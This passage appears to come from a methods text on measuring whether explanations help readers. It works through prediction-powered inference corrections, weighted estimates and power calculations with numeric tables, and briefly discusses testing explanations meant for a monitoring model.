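From the 200 human readings alone, the standard error would be √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0339. The correction therefore makes the estimate less precise, by as much as discarding 45 of the human readings would. The table compares this model with one that gets nearly the same items right as people do.

| | Differ on 30% of shared items | Differ on 10% of shared items |
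|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on 2,000 items | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model's accuracy on 200 shared items | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| People's accuracy on 200 shared items | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Items on which only the model is right | 44 | 14 |
| Items on which only the person is right | 16 | 6 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Standard error, human readings only | 0.0339 | 0.0339 |
| Standard error, corrected estimate | 0.0385 | 0.0244 |

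The second model gives about the same precision as 386 human readings, so using it is like nearly doubling the human sample. With the 14-point gap, even a large number of model readings improves on the human readings alone only if the model and people differ on fewer than about 23% of the items.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this problem by giving the model's readings a weight:

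weighted estimate = people's accuracy on shared items + weight × (model's accuracy on model-only items − model's accuracy on shared items)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. The data determine the best weight, which is higher when the model tends to be right on the same items as people. For the first model it is about 0.32, so the estimate is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.02 ≈ 0.646, with a standard error of about 0.032. This is slightly more precise than using the human readings alone, but the 2,000 model readings add only as much precision as about 19 more human readings would. For the second model, the best weight is about 0.73 and the standard error falls to 0.023.

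In large samples, the weighted estimate is essentially always at least as precise as one based on the human readings alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same method to automatic evaluation metrics. Its title suggests a practical way to compare simulators, which is to count the human readings each one saves.

Researchers can also use these calculations to plan a study. To reach a standard error of 0.025 in the example, they would need about 369 human readings without a model, 339 with the first model and 161 with the second. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this. It warns that researchers who treat machine predictions as trusted measurements will underestimate how much data they need.

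*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) showed that when a model grades another model's answers and is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A simulator that closely tracks people's successes and failures can reduce that number further. In the example, the second model with its best weight is equivalent to about 448 human readings, more than twice the 200 that people supplied.

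The method requires the shared items and the model-only items to come from the same population, because a bias measured on easy questions may not apply to hard ones. If a test set includes extra target errors, both parts therefore need the same proportion of them. The simulator must also be independent of the test data, which is another reason to choose its prompt using other items.

Researchers can correct an explanation gain in the same way if people and the model both make predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose the model gains 16 points on the 2,000 items and 15 on the 200 shared ones, where people gain 2. The corrected gain is 16 − (15 − 2) = 3 points. But if a different person reads each shared item in each condition, people's gain alone has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Unless the model's gains closely follow people's from item to item, 200 items are far too few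 to show that the explanations help.

The correction also applies only to the average. It leaves the model's predictions on the other 2,000 items unchanged, so it can't show which explanations mislead people.

### When the intended reader is a model

Some explanations are meant for another AI system. For example, one model may read another's reasoning to decide whether to stop an action or to find the cause of unusual behavior. If the test uses the same model that will do this work, it measures the accuracy researchers care about, and they don't need people to confirm the result. Poché and colleagues note more generally that changing the simulator changes what a test evaluates.

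The other precautions still apply. A monitoring model that predicts equally well without explanations doesn't need them, and an explanation that leaks labels in the test may be useless in practice. If the developer replaces the monitoring model, the new one needs its own test. If a person has to act on the monitoring model's report, the report is also an explanation for a human reader, and only a test with people can show whether it helps them.

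Studies like the one by Mayne and colleagues test only whether explanations contain information that some model can use. Such studies also don't need human readers, unless the researchers claim that the explanations help people.

Mills and colleagues intend ALMANACS for fast, automated screening of explanation methods. A developer might use a model to reduce 50 versions of an explanation method to five, then test those five with people. The human test will reveal any of the five that don't help, but not any useful versions that the model rejected. Adding a few randomly chosen rejected versions to the human test would show whether the model often rejects useful ones.
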